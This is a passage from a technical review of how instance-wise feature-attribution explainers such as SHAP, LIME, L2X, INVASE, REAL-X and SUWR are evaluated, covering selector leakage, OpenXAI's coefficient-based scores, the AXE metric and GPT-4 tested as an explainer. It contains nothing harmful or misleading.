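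Results on Syn4 and Syn5 are harder to interpret because formula A is difficult even without switching between formulas. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ helps predict the label unless the other is known. On Syn1, where these two features matter for every sample, LIME found only 13.8% of them and SHAP found 60.4%. Their errors on Syn4 therefore reflect both the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the switch between formulas.

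SHAP and LIME explain a trained model, so scoring them against the formula that generated the data is also a problem. If the model has not learned the switch, a faithful explanation of it will score poorly. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) trained one network on all eleven features of Syn6 and another on only the relevant features of each sample. The first ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 69% of the time, compared with 90% for the second. Some of the errors that Yoon and colleagues counted against SHAP and LIME may therefore come from the model.

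### Explaining the formula itself

Amoukou and Brunel avoided this problem in 2025 by giving SHAP and LIME the true formula as the model to explain. They compared the two with global LOCO and with R-LOCO, their own regional method, which averages LOCO scores within groups of similar samples. Their three models all have independent features that are uniform on $[-1, 1]$:

- the switch model, which returns $X_1 + X_2$ or $X_3 + X_4$ depending on $X_6$
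- a nonlinear version, which returns $X_1 + X_2^2 + \sqrt{|X_3|}$ if $X_{10} \le 0$ and $X_4 + X_5^2 + \sqrt{|X_6|}$ otherwise
- a model with two switches, which adds a multiple of $X_1X_2$ or $X_4X_5$, depending on $X_3$, to a multiple of $X_6X_7$ or $X_9X_{10}$, depending on $X_8$

For each sample with $k$ active features, Amoukou and Brunel counted how many of them were among a method's top $k$. The table gives this count as a share of $k$, averaged over 50 runs. The first row gives the calculated score for random guessing.

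| Share of active features in the top $k$ | Switch model | Nonlinear version | Two switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Global LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Any constant list of active features would score 0.50, as LOCO did. LIME scored higher than a constant list only on the switch model, and SHAP never did.

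R-LOCO did much better, but its lead shrank as the models became more complex. With two switches, there are four regions to find, and R-LOCO's score fell to 0.67. A variant that finds the regions with a decision tree scored 0.50, no better than the constant list. When Amoukou and Brunel supplied the true regions, R-LOCO's score rose to 0.94, so most of its errors came from grouping the samples wrongly.

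Exact SHAP values put 80% of the switch model's active features in the top two, but Amoukou and Brunel report about half that, close to blind guessing, even though they used the SHAP package's exact algorithm. The paper's text also gives a range of 30% to 66% for SHAP and LIME, while its table gives 30% to 53%. Until someone reproduces the experiment, the calculated 80% is the safer figure for exact SHAP in this model, which still means missing one active feature in five.

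How serious those misses are depends on how the test defines an active feature. It counts a feature as active if its coefficient is not zero, even if its value for the sample is close to zero. With an even split, SHAP ranks an inactive feature above an active one only if the inactive feature's value is more than three times as large. SHAP therefore tends to miss active features that contributed little to the output. Explainers that give every sample in a region the same scores, such as R-LOCO, avoid this problem.

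The answer key is also unsuitable for judging explanations of why an output differs from the population average. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge that a "ground truth explanation" is difficult to define, and they advise caution in extending their results beyond piecewise linear models. They also tested their own regional explainer on models made up of distinct regions, which suit that kind of method.

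Amoukou and Brunel also excluded the switching features from the scoring because these features could count as globally important, which might bias the comparison. As a result, the test does not measure whether an explanation shows why a particular formula applied. Chen and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues instead counted the switching feature as relevant to every sample.

*Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (2026) proposes ℓ-MCR, a more recent method that moves away from explaining a single model. It searches for a neighbourhood around the case where the model or the data behave consistently, then measures how much all the nearly optimal models for that neighbourhood rely on each feature. An answer key based on one formula therefore fits such a method less well. The paper tests ℓ-MCR on synthetic and real data.

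### One selector for all samples

SHAP and LIME start afresh for each sample and may need thousands of model evaluations. L2X and INVASE instead train one neural network, the selector, to choose features for any sample. L2X works as follows:

1. The selector receives all the features of a sample and gives each one a weight.
2. A random draw based on these weights picks up to $k$ features. During training, L2X replaces the draw with a smooth approximation, so that a small change in the weights has a gradual effect.
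3. L2X sets all the other features to zero and passes the result to a second network, the predictor, which estimates the output of the model under explanation.
4. Training adjusts both networks together to make the predictor's estimates more accurate.
5. After training, L2X needs only the selector. A single pass gives the weights for a new sample, and the $k$ features with the largest weights are the explanation.

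INVASE lets the number of selected features vary. Its selector gives each feature a probability of selection, and a separate random draw for each feature determines whether it is included. A penalty for every selected feature keeps the list short. A third network, the baseline, predicts from all the features, and subtracting its performance from the predictor's makes training less noisy.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the shared training goal of such methods as

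$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S) - \lambda\, |S|\big]$$

where $q$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label $y$ after receiving only the selected features $x_S$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per feature. L2X fixes a maximum length $k$ instead of using a penalty. The goal rewards short lists from which the predictor can recover the label. But the selector receives the whole sample and trains together with the predictor, so the two networks can develop a private code.

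### Encoding the answer in the selection

Oosterhuis and colleagues give a small example of such a code. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the selector reveals | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $x_2 = 0$ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor is always right, even though one term is not enough to determine a sum of two. Given only $x_1 = 1$, sums of 1 and 2 are equally likely. The predictor can answer 2 because the selector reveals $x_1$ only when both features are 1, so the choice of $x_1$ implies that $x_2 = 1$. A user who read the selection as an explanation would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ played no part.

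Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective favours such codes. If the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector picks at most one feature per sample. It works out the class from the whole sample and then picks the feature that stands for that class, so the predictor only has to learn which feature stands for which class.

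They demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels and ten classes. L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that used all the pixels. One pixel's value cannot contain that much information about the digit, so most of the information must have come from the pixel's position.

### Omitting the switching feature

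A selector can also leave out a feature that affects every sample. In Syn4, it can use $x_{11}$ to choose whether to reveal $x_1$ and $x_2$ or $x_3$ to $x_6$. The predictor learns to apply formula A to the first set and formula B to the second, so including $x_{11}$ would add to the penalty without improving the prediction.

Jethani and colleagues proved that the optimal selector leaves out the switching feature whenever each formula uses a different set of features and the penalty rises with the number selected. They also measured how often this happened on their versions of Syn4 to Syn6, testing methods that included REAL-X, their own alternative.

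| How often the method selected $x_{11}$ | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The correct rate is 100% in every column. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's occasional selection of $x_{11}$ to incomplete training, since a fully optimised INVASE would never select it. L2X selects a fixed number of features, which can leave room for $x_{11}$ without penalty.

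Incomplete training may also explain why INVASE did so well at first, since a selector can become worse at explaining as it improves at its training goal. Yoon and colleagues reported a TPR of 99.8% on Syn4. Leaving out $x_{11}$ lowers a sample's TPR by at least a fifth, so INVASE can have missed $x_{11}$ for at most about 1% of samples. In later runs, Jethani and colleagues found that it missed $x_{11}$ for 59% of samples, and Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it did so for 44%.

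In medicine, such an omission could hide an important step in a prediction. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes heart imaging important for predicting death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more informative. A selector trained in this way could select the relevant scan for each patient but never select troponin.

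### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect hidden codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a predictor, EVAL-X, separately from the selector. During training, a coin toss decided whether to keep or hide each feature of each sample. The pattern of hidden features therefore carried no information about the label, and EVAL-X had to learn to predict the label from the visible values. They then gave EVAL-X the features that a selector had chosen and checked whether it could predict the label. Retraining a predictor on the selector's choices would not work as a test, because that predictor could learn the same code.

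REAL-X turns this test into a training method. It trains its predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does, and trains the selector to find short lists of features from which that predictor can predict well. The predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, so it cannot learn to infer the label from which features were selected. Jethani and colleagues also built a control, BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

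| Accuracy on handwritten digits | Method's own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Given only the single pixel that L2X selected, EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X and REAL-X use the same optimisation technique, so the difference between them suggests that joint training caused most of the loss. BASE-X also selected the switching feature in only 35% of Syn4 samples.

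Two radiologists compared the four methods on 50 chest X-rays, judging whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29.

REAL-X's more complete lists also contained more irrelevant features. On Syn4, its FDR was 10.7%, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. It selected 98.4% of the relevant features, compared with 80.6% for INVASE. On FDR alone, INVASE would have ranked higher, even though it usually left out the switching feature.

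### Selectors that cannot peek

REAL-X prevents a private code, but its selector still receives the whole sample before choosing what to reveal. This matters, for example, when the target is the sum of two features. A predictor trained on random selections would predict 1 given no features, 1.5 given a single feature equal to 1, and 0.5 given a single feature equal to 0. The selector can exploit these predictions by revealing nothing when the features differ, which makes the prediction exactly right, and revealing one feature when they match.

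This selector reveals half a feature per sample on average, and the mean squared error is 0.125. A selector that revealed the same average number of features but decided at random when to reveal one would have an error of 0.375. The extra accuracy comes from the choice of what to reveal, so the revealed features do not fully explain how the selector and predictor reached the answer.

Oosterhuis and colleagues call this leakage. They prove that a selector is free of leakage exactly when the probability of selecting a set of features depends only on the values of those features. In Syn4, selecting $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_{11}$ can meet this condition, because $x_{11}$, which determines the choice, is one of the selected features. Selecting only $x_1$ and $x_2$ because $x_{11}$ is negative violates the condition, so omitting the switching feature is a form of leakage.

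One test for leakage in existing methods compared their errors on a small problem with ten binary features to the lowest error possible without leakage, calculated for each average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a neural network for tables with built-in feature selection, all had errors below this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from only two features, although the label depended on all ten.

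Their own method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), prevents leakage by choosing features in steps. The first choice uses none of the sample's values. Every later choice, including the decision to stop, can depend only on features already revealed, and the method cannot remove a feature once it has chosen it. The order of the choices shows the user how the prediction developed.

The next table compares selectors on Syn4 as Oosterhuis and colleagues measured them.

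| Selector on Syn4 | Selected $x_{11}$ | TPR | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% |

Although REAL-X is designed to select features separately for each sample, its scores are almost identical to those of the perfect global selector, which has a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 43%. In this run, it may have selected much the same seven features for every sample. Jethani and colleagues measured an FDR of only 10.7% for REAL-X on the same kind of data. Different penalties might explain the gap, since a lower penalty produces longer lists of features.

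SUWR learned to reveal $x_{11}$ first, which is the best first choice on Syn4 because $x_{11}$ is relevant to every sample. On other problems, choosing the first feature without seeing any values can reveal a feature that wasn't needed. For example, if the label is the product of two features that are each 0 or 1, a single 0 determines it. A selector with access to both features would reveal only the 0, but SUWR may have to reveal a 1 before it finds the 0.

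## How evaluation scores can reward the same ranking for every sample

Synthetic tests rely on a formula that determines the right features for each sample. Nobody has such a formula for a model trained on real data, so researchers use other scores. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) provides a set of these scores along with six explainers, seven real datasets and 16 trained models, and later papers treat it as a standard benchmark. On its linear models, an explainer can get a perfect score by listing the features in the same order for every sample.

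### Agreement with a linear model's coefficients

OpenXAI's linear models are logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a coefficient, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. Agarwal and colleagues treat the coefficients as the correct explanation. Six scores measure how well an explainer matches them:

- Feature agreement is the share of the explainer's top $k$ features that are also among the $k$ largest coefficients.
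- Rank agreement counts only those that are also in the same position.
- Sign agreement and signed rank agreement add the condition that the signs match.
- Rank correlation compares the two complete rankings.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate each score for up to 1,000 test samples and report the average. The coefficients are the same for all samples, so a constant ranking that matches them gets the maximum score.

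The next table gives results for a home-equity loan dataset with 23 features. The last column is a different kind of score, the prediction gap, which measures how much the output changes when noise disturbs the top features.

| Explainer | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Pairwise agreement | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.923 | 0.076 |
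| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.599 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.603 | 0.045 |
| Random ranking | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.500 | 0.039 |

The gradient gets a perfect score by ranking the features in the same order for every sample. In a logistic regression, the gradient with respect to feature $i$ is $p(1-p)\,w_i$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $w_i$ is the coefficient. The factor $p(1-p)$ varies between samples but is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change their order.

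Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the sample's own feature value. This lets the ranking vary between samples and lowers rank agreement from 1.000 to 0.029, which is worse than random. SHAP scores about as badly. Its sign agreement is the same as its feature agreement, so wrong signs are not the cause.

Integrated Gradients also gets perfect scores. Its usual form multiplies the average slope by the feature's distance from a baseline, so its rankings should vary between samples as well. But *In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenXAI's default settings, and one of the settings it lists leaves out this multiplication. The method then returns only the average slope, which again follows the coefficients.

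A model with two features shows what the scores penalise. Suppose that the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 and that both features average zero. For the sample $x = (0.1, 2)$, the contributions are

$$0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07, \qquad 0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$$

The second feature accounts for almost 90% of this sample's output, and SHAP ranks it first. This ranking is wrong when judged by the coefficients. Feature agreement for a list of one, rank agreement at either length, and pairwise agreement are all 0. If the features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, exact SHAP values put the second feature first for 26% of samples, and the benchmark marks all of these rankings as errors.

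The disagreement can affect most samples when there are more features. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulates credit scores from the formula

$$850 + 2.5\,\text{History} - 15\,\text{Inquiries} - 4\,\text{Delinquencies} - 100\,\text{Utilization}$$

The four features are independent and uniform, with ranges of 0–50, 0–10, 0–24 and 0–1. Utilization has the largest raw coefficient and history the smallest, mainly because of their units. If each feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, inquiries have the largest coefficient. But they make the largest contribution for only 46% of applicants, and they contribute nothing for an applicant with five inquiries, the average. A score that counts inquiries as the correct top feature for every applicant would therefore mark exact SHAP values wrong for 54% of them.

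### The case for using coefficients

The best defence of this scoring is that a linear model is equally sensitive everywhere. If an applicant asks which feature would change her score most when moved by a tenth of its range, the answer is inquiries, whatever her current values. An explainer that gave different applicants different answers to this question would be wrong.

Contributions also depend on a reference value, which is a weakness slopes don't have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that multiplying gradients by inputs, with zero as the reference, can confuse "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

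However, people often ask what raised or lowered their own score, and a slope can give the wrong answer. An applicant with two inquiries has three fewer than average, so inquiries raise her score by 45 points compared with the average, even though the coefficient is negative. Carmichael and Scheirer make this objection to using gradients as the correct answer in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021). They build models as sums of separate terms, so they know what each term contributes to a given sample. Where two features interact within a term, they compare the explanation with the whole term. *XAI-Units* (2025) also calculates its correct attributions relative to a baseline, usually zero.

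Whether explainers are scored against a model's slopes or its feature contributions can reverse which one does better. LIME beats SHAP by a wide margin on OpenXAI's coefficient scores, but SHAP did best when Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers, including LIME. The models and settings also differed, but scoring against slopes or contributions would favour different methods even if they hadn't. All five explainers became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

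Even if we accept the defence, these scores cannot test instance-wise explanation. If the right ranking is the same for every sample, we cannot tell from a perfect score whether an explainer would change its ranking when the right one changes.

OpenXAI's synthetic data generator can be used to build a harder test. It creates well-separated clusters of samples and randomly picks which features affect the label in each cluster, with a probability of one in four per feature. A list of the relevant features for one cluster would therefore include, on average, only a quarter of those for another. However, the published agreement scores compare explanations with logistic regression coefficients, which are the same for every sample.

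### The prediction gap

For neural networks, which have no single list of coefficients, OpenXAI measures what happens when noise disturbs the features. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is

$$\mathrm{PGI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|$$

where $x'$ is the sample with a little random noise added to the explainer's top $k$ features. A large gap means that the explainer found features to which the model is sensitive. The companion score, PGU, adds the noise to all the other features, and there a small gap is better.

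A constant ranking is still the best possible answer when the model is linear. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap is

$$\mathrm{PGI} = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} w_j^2}$$

This formula does not use the sample's own values. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, naming the first feature scores 0.056 and naming the second scores 0.024, even for a sample whose output came almost entirely from the second. In a logistic regression, the size of the gap varies with the predicted probability, but the best ranking does not. This is why the gradient also ties with LIME for the best prediction gap score on the home-equity data.

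For a nonlinear model, PGI can detect a ranking that is the same for every sample. In the switch model, which returns $X_1 + X_2$ or $X_3 + X_4$ depending on $X_6$, take a sample with $x_6 = -0.5$ and the same noise. Naming $X_1$ and $X_2$ scores 0.113, while naming $X_3$ and $X_4$ scores 0. A list that always names $X_1$ and $X_2$ would get half of the attainable score if the samples were split evenly between the two sums, but 95% if only 5% of them used $X_3 + X_4$. Naming $X_6$ also adds almost nothing to the score unless the sample is close to the threshold, because small noise will not otherwise move it to the other side.

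Noise that is too narrow or too wide also causes problems. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns 1 if $X_1$ is positive and ignores $X_2$. For a sample at $(2, 2)$, noise has to reach two units before it changes the class, so narrower noise gives both features a gap of zero. But noise that wide often produces samples unlike any in the data, and nobody knows whether the model behaves sensibly on them.

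Rawal and colleagues also point out that such a score tends to favour an explainer that uses the same sort of noise. If the score measures how well an explanation predicts the model's response to random noise, the explanation fitted to that noise scores best by definition. Depending on the noise, that explanation is LIME, SHAP or the gradient. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds a related problem in deletion and insertion scores, which switch features between their real values and stand-ins. The choice of stand-in heavily affects how explainers rank on these scores.

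### AXE and its three principles

Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for scoring explanations. The first, local contextualization, is that a score should not prefer the same explanation for every sample. The second, model relativism, is that a score should not prefer the same explanation for every model. The third is that a score should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data.

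| Score | Allows for different samples | Allows for different models | Uses only realistic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six agreement scores | No | No | Yes |
| PGI and PGU | Yes | Yes | No |
| AXE, their own score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agreement scores fail to distinguish models because they mostly compare the order and signs of feature importances. Models with coefficients of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98) rank their features in the same order, so an explanation that puts the first feature only slightly above the second gets a full score for both. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, add that this hides differences between models that predict almost equally well. The "Yes" for PGI and PGU in the first column is true of models in general, but the prediction gap formula shows that it is not true of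 linear models.

AXE, short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation", asks whether the features in an explanation are enough to predict what the model did. It works as follows for a model that sorts samples into two classes:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest absolute attributions for a sample.
2. Drop all the other columns from the dataset.
3. Find the $k$ samples that are closest to this one on the remaining features.
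4. Let those neighbours vote, using the classes that the model gave them rather than their true labels.
5. Record whether the vote matches the model's class for the sample.
6. Repeat this for every sample with that sample's own features, and report the share of matches.

An analyst who doesn't want to choose $n$ can repeat the procedure for every possible $n$ and combine the results. In one example, Rawal and colleagues explained a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0 on AXE, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. This order is almost the reverse of OpenXAI's for linear models, although it comes from only one prediction.

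A ranking that varies by sample can get a higher AXE score than a fixed one, even when the model is linear. Suppose that the model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 returns the positive class when its output is above zero, that both features are independent and standard normal, and that there are enough neighbours for a reliable vote. Always naming the first feature gives an AXE score of 87% for $n = 1$. Naming the feature with the larger contribution gives 100%, because the larger of two contributions determines the sign of their sum, yet OpenXAI marks this ranking wrong for 26% of samples.

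### AXE on the switch model

An explanation of the switch model might list the active features but leave out the switching feature, $X_6$. Let the class be positive when the output is above zero, and take a sample that uses $X_1 + X_2$. Neighbours chosen on $X_1$ and $X_2$ alone can have any value of $X_6$, so half of them use $X_3 + X_4$. Almost all the neighbours that use $X_1 + X_2$ share the sample's class, but those that use $X_3 + X_4$ share it only half the time. Each neighbour therefore has about a 75% chance of sharing the sample's class.

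The correct active features score 75% with one neighbour and 90% with five, because the vote corrects some of the errors. The next table assumes five neighbours, plenty of data, and no sample counted as its own neighbour.

| Features in the explanation | Even split | 5% minority: all samples | 5% minority: minority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sample's two active features | 90% | 97.7% | 55% |
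| $X_1$ and $X_2$ for everyone | 70% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Each sample's active features and $X_6$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AXE clearly separates the correct lists from the constant one when the split is even, but the difference is only 0.2 percentage points when the minority is 5% of the samples. Even among minority samples, the right pair scores barely higher than the wrong one, because 95% of the neighbours chosen on $X_3$ and $X_4$ follow the majority's formula. Adding $X_6$, the switching feature, solves this by restricting the neighbours to samples on the same side. AXE therefore gives a higher score to explanations that include the switching feature, which PGI rarely does.

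AXE also has a loophole similar to the leakage that Oosterhuis and colleagues found in trained selectors. Suppose that eight features have no effect on the output and that both classes are equally common. The nearest neighbour on any one of these features shares the sample's class half of the time. For 99.6% of samples, an explainer could find at least one feature whose nearest neighbour shares the sample's class. If it ranked that feature first, AXE with $n = 1$ and $k = 1$ would rate its useless explanations as almost perfect. Using more neighbours would make such features harder to find. Ordinary explainers do not search for them, but a method trained to maximise AXE might.

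### Language models as explainers

Kroeger and colleagues used OpenXAI's scores to test whether language models can explain other models. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on five tabular datasets and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which features mattered for individual predictions. Both language models are old, but the scoring would cause the same problems with newer ones.

The basic prompt described the neighbourhood of one sample. Kroeger and colleagues made 10,000 slightly altered copies of the sample and picked 16 for which the model being explained was most confident, with both classes equally represented where possible. For each of the 16, the prompt listed how much every feature had changed and how the predicted class had changed, with letters in place of feature names. The language model was then asked to rank the most important features. In a second, guided prompt,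 it was also asked to rate each feature from 0 to 100 and build up the ranking one feature at a time.

The next table gives GPT-4's results with the guided prompt for the four datasets in the main comparison, averaged over 100 samples and over lists of one to three features.

| Dataset | Rank agreement: GPT-4 | SHAP | Random | PGI on a neural network: GPT-4 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 0.742 | 0.556 | 0.232 | 0.104 | 0.115 |
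| Reoffending | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.127 | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| Credit default | 0.594 | 0.161 | 0.095 | 0.165 | 0.173 |
| Income | 0.622 | 0.150 | 0.053 | 0.208 | 0.228 |

Kroeger and colleagues conclude that language models can explain predictions about as faithfully as established methods. The rank agreement scores cannot support this for instance-wise explanations, because they come from comparing every answer with the same coefficients. In two of the paper's sample replies, GPT-4 ranked the four blood-donation features A, C, B, D for one donor and A, B, C, D for another. Kroeger and colleagues marked the first correct and the second incorrect, because A, C, B, D counts as the right answer for every donor.

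With the basic prompt, GPT-4's choice of the single most important feature matched the largest coefficient in 100% of its usable replies for credit default, 98.8% for blood donation, 71.6% for income and 1.1% for reoffending. A score of 100% means that GPT-4 named the same feature every time. Kroeger and colleagues attribute the 1.1% to a habit of listing features in alphabetical order when they seemed about equally important. Alphabetical order also produces a constant ranking, which this scoring marks as always right if feature A has the largest coefficient and always wrong if it doesn't.

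The default prompt gave changes in the features but not the sample's own values, so GPT-4 could not have ranked the features by contribution or worked out that one contributed 0.6 rather than 0.07. When Kroeger and colleagues listed the altered samples themselves, which show roughly where the original sample lies, the scores were lower. They suggest that listing the changes saves the language model from having to calculate them, but the result also fits a scoring system in which the sample's own values don't matter.

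A third prompt gave GPT-4 example samples ranked by an established explainer and asked it to rank the features of a new sample. When the examples came from the gradient of a logistic regression, they all had the same ranking, so GPT-4 only had to copy it. Its rank agreement was 0.996 for blood donation and 0.990 for reoffending. When the examples came from SHAP, GPT-4 scored 0.216 for reoffending and SHAP itself scored 0.200. Kroeger and colleagues take results like these as evidence that GPT-4 can mimic the explainer. But both scores measure agreement with the coefficients, so GPT-4 and SHAP could have similarly low scores without agreeing with each other.

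The neural networks were a fairer test because their slopes can vary between samples. GPT-4's prediction gaps were close to those of the gradient method, but Kroeger and colleagues compared GPT-4 only with established explainers and a random ranking. If the same few features dominate for most samples, using one ranking for every sample might have scored just as well.

Their tests on product, film and restaurant reviews come closer to instance-wise explanation, because each explanation has to use words from the review being explained. The score was the change in predicted probability after removing the top words. The table for these tests again gives averages over lists of one to three words.

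| Reviews | GPT-4, basic prompt | GPT-4, guided prompt | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.409 | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.304 |
| IMDb | 0.332 | 0.318 | 0.486 | 0.291 |
| Yelp | 0.300 | 0.349 | 0.382 | 0.271 |

GPT-4 beat random choice on every dataset, although its advantage on IMDb was within the margin of error. Even on IMDb, a global explanation could do well if someone ranked the whole vocabulary once, with words such as "wonderful" and "awful" at the top, and picked the highest-ranked words in each review. Comparing GPT-4 with such a list would show how much it had learned about the particular review from the 16 examples.

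Other work deliberately uses language models to write global explanations. Li has GPT-4o write a list of rules for a whole dataset, predict outcomes from the rules and revise those that led to errors. The process runs several times, and the final explanation keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the versions. One such claim is that a high bank balance makes a customer more likely to leave if the customer joined recently. The explanation is the same for every customer, but this rule applies only to recent ones. Conditional rules like this could describe the switch model perfectly. However, most versions might omit a rule that matters only to a small group, and the majority vote would then drop it.

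### Checks that can expose a constant ranking

A simple check is to test a constant ranking alongside the explainers. An analyst can average an explainer's absolute attributions over the training data, rank the features by that average, and use the same ranking for every test sample. Any advantage the explainer has over this baseline must come from adapting to the sample. On OpenXAI's logistic regressions, the gradient has no advantage because it gives every sample the same ranking as the baseline.

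Two of the studies already described included such a baseline. In Georgiades and Varnava's simulations, it was nearly as good as individual scores at finding the most important intervention. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's main test on GPT-2, it ordered the active features by effect size about as well as individual SHAP values did.

Swapping explanations between samples tests the same thing in another way. Let $q(x_i, e_i)$ be the score of explanation $e_i$ for sample $x_i$, and let $\pi$ be a random reordering of the samples. The loss from swapping is

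$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(x_i, e_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(x_i, e_{\pi(i)})$$

Shuffling explanations among samples doesn't change the score of a constant ranking, since every sample has the same explanation. On a linear model, it doesn't change OpenXAI's agreement scores for any other explainer either. These scores compare each explanation $e_i$ with the model's coefficients and ignore the sample $x_i$, so shuffling only reorders the terms being averaged. If an analyst shuffled SHAP's explanations among all the loan applicants, the average scores would stay the same.

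A better score can fall sharply when explanations are randomly swapped between samples. In the evenly split switch model, lists of active features that are right for every sample would be right for only half of them after the swap. With a 5% minority, the loss is just 9.5 percentage points, because most swaps are between majority samples. Swapping explanations between samples that the model may treat differently is more informative.

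Choosing pairs carefully also exposes explainers that vary for the wrong reason. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explainer that fits one function per feature for the whole dataset. Each feature's score is the average change in the expected prediction from learning its value. In the evenly split switch model, with enough data, $X_1$ would get $0.5\,x_1$, $X_3$ would get $0.5\,x_3$ and $X_6$ would get zero. These scores change with the sample's values, so the explainer could do better than a constant ranking. But two samples that differ only in their side of the switch would get identical explanations, even though the model uses different features for them. Swapping explanations within such pairs would reveal this problem.

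As a last check, an analyst can look beyond the mean and report the share of samples for which an explainer does worse than the constant ranking, or its score for the worst-served group. OpenXAI already compares average scores between groups such as men and women, and Agarwal and colleagues found notable gaps in PGU for SHAP and Gradient × Input on the income data. But if men and women are equally likely to be in the 5% minority of the switch model, a constant ranking would score 95% for both. In that case, a gap appears only when the analyst groups the samples by how the model treats them, for example by the side of the switch.

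## Patients, loan applicants and people who read explanations

Researchers who study hospital or loan records can count how often an individual's top features differ from the global ranking. Both may be right when they differ, because one describes a single person and the other describes the whole dataset. The explainer may also have distorted either one, but researchers can't tell from the count because they don't have the true feature importances to compare against.

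### Rare risks in a mortality model

Lundberg and colleagues built a mortality model from a health survey from 1971 to 1974 and records of who had died by 1992, about a third of the participants. Some medical tests that ranked low globally had large effects for a few people, and these effects always raised the predicted risk. They infer that there are many ways to die abnormally early when a measurement is out of range, but not many ways to live abnormally long. A doctor who used the global ranking to explain each patient's risk would therefore omit warnings for people with unusual test results, but would rarely omit good news.

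Even the same measurement could affect two people's predicted risk differently. Many people in the survey had a systolic blood pressure of 180, but the model added more risk for this reading in younger people than in older ones. In a second dataset, of 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, Lundberg and colleagues predicted who would reach end-stage disease within four years. A high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, was also high. The kidney results are evidence that features interact, but not that some features have large effects in only a few patients.

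Sampling error cannot explain the long tails in the mortality model, because the algorithm calculates SHAP values for trees exactly. But the values describe the model, not the patients. Few people had extreme test results, so the model had little data on how dangerous those results were.

### How often the top feature differs

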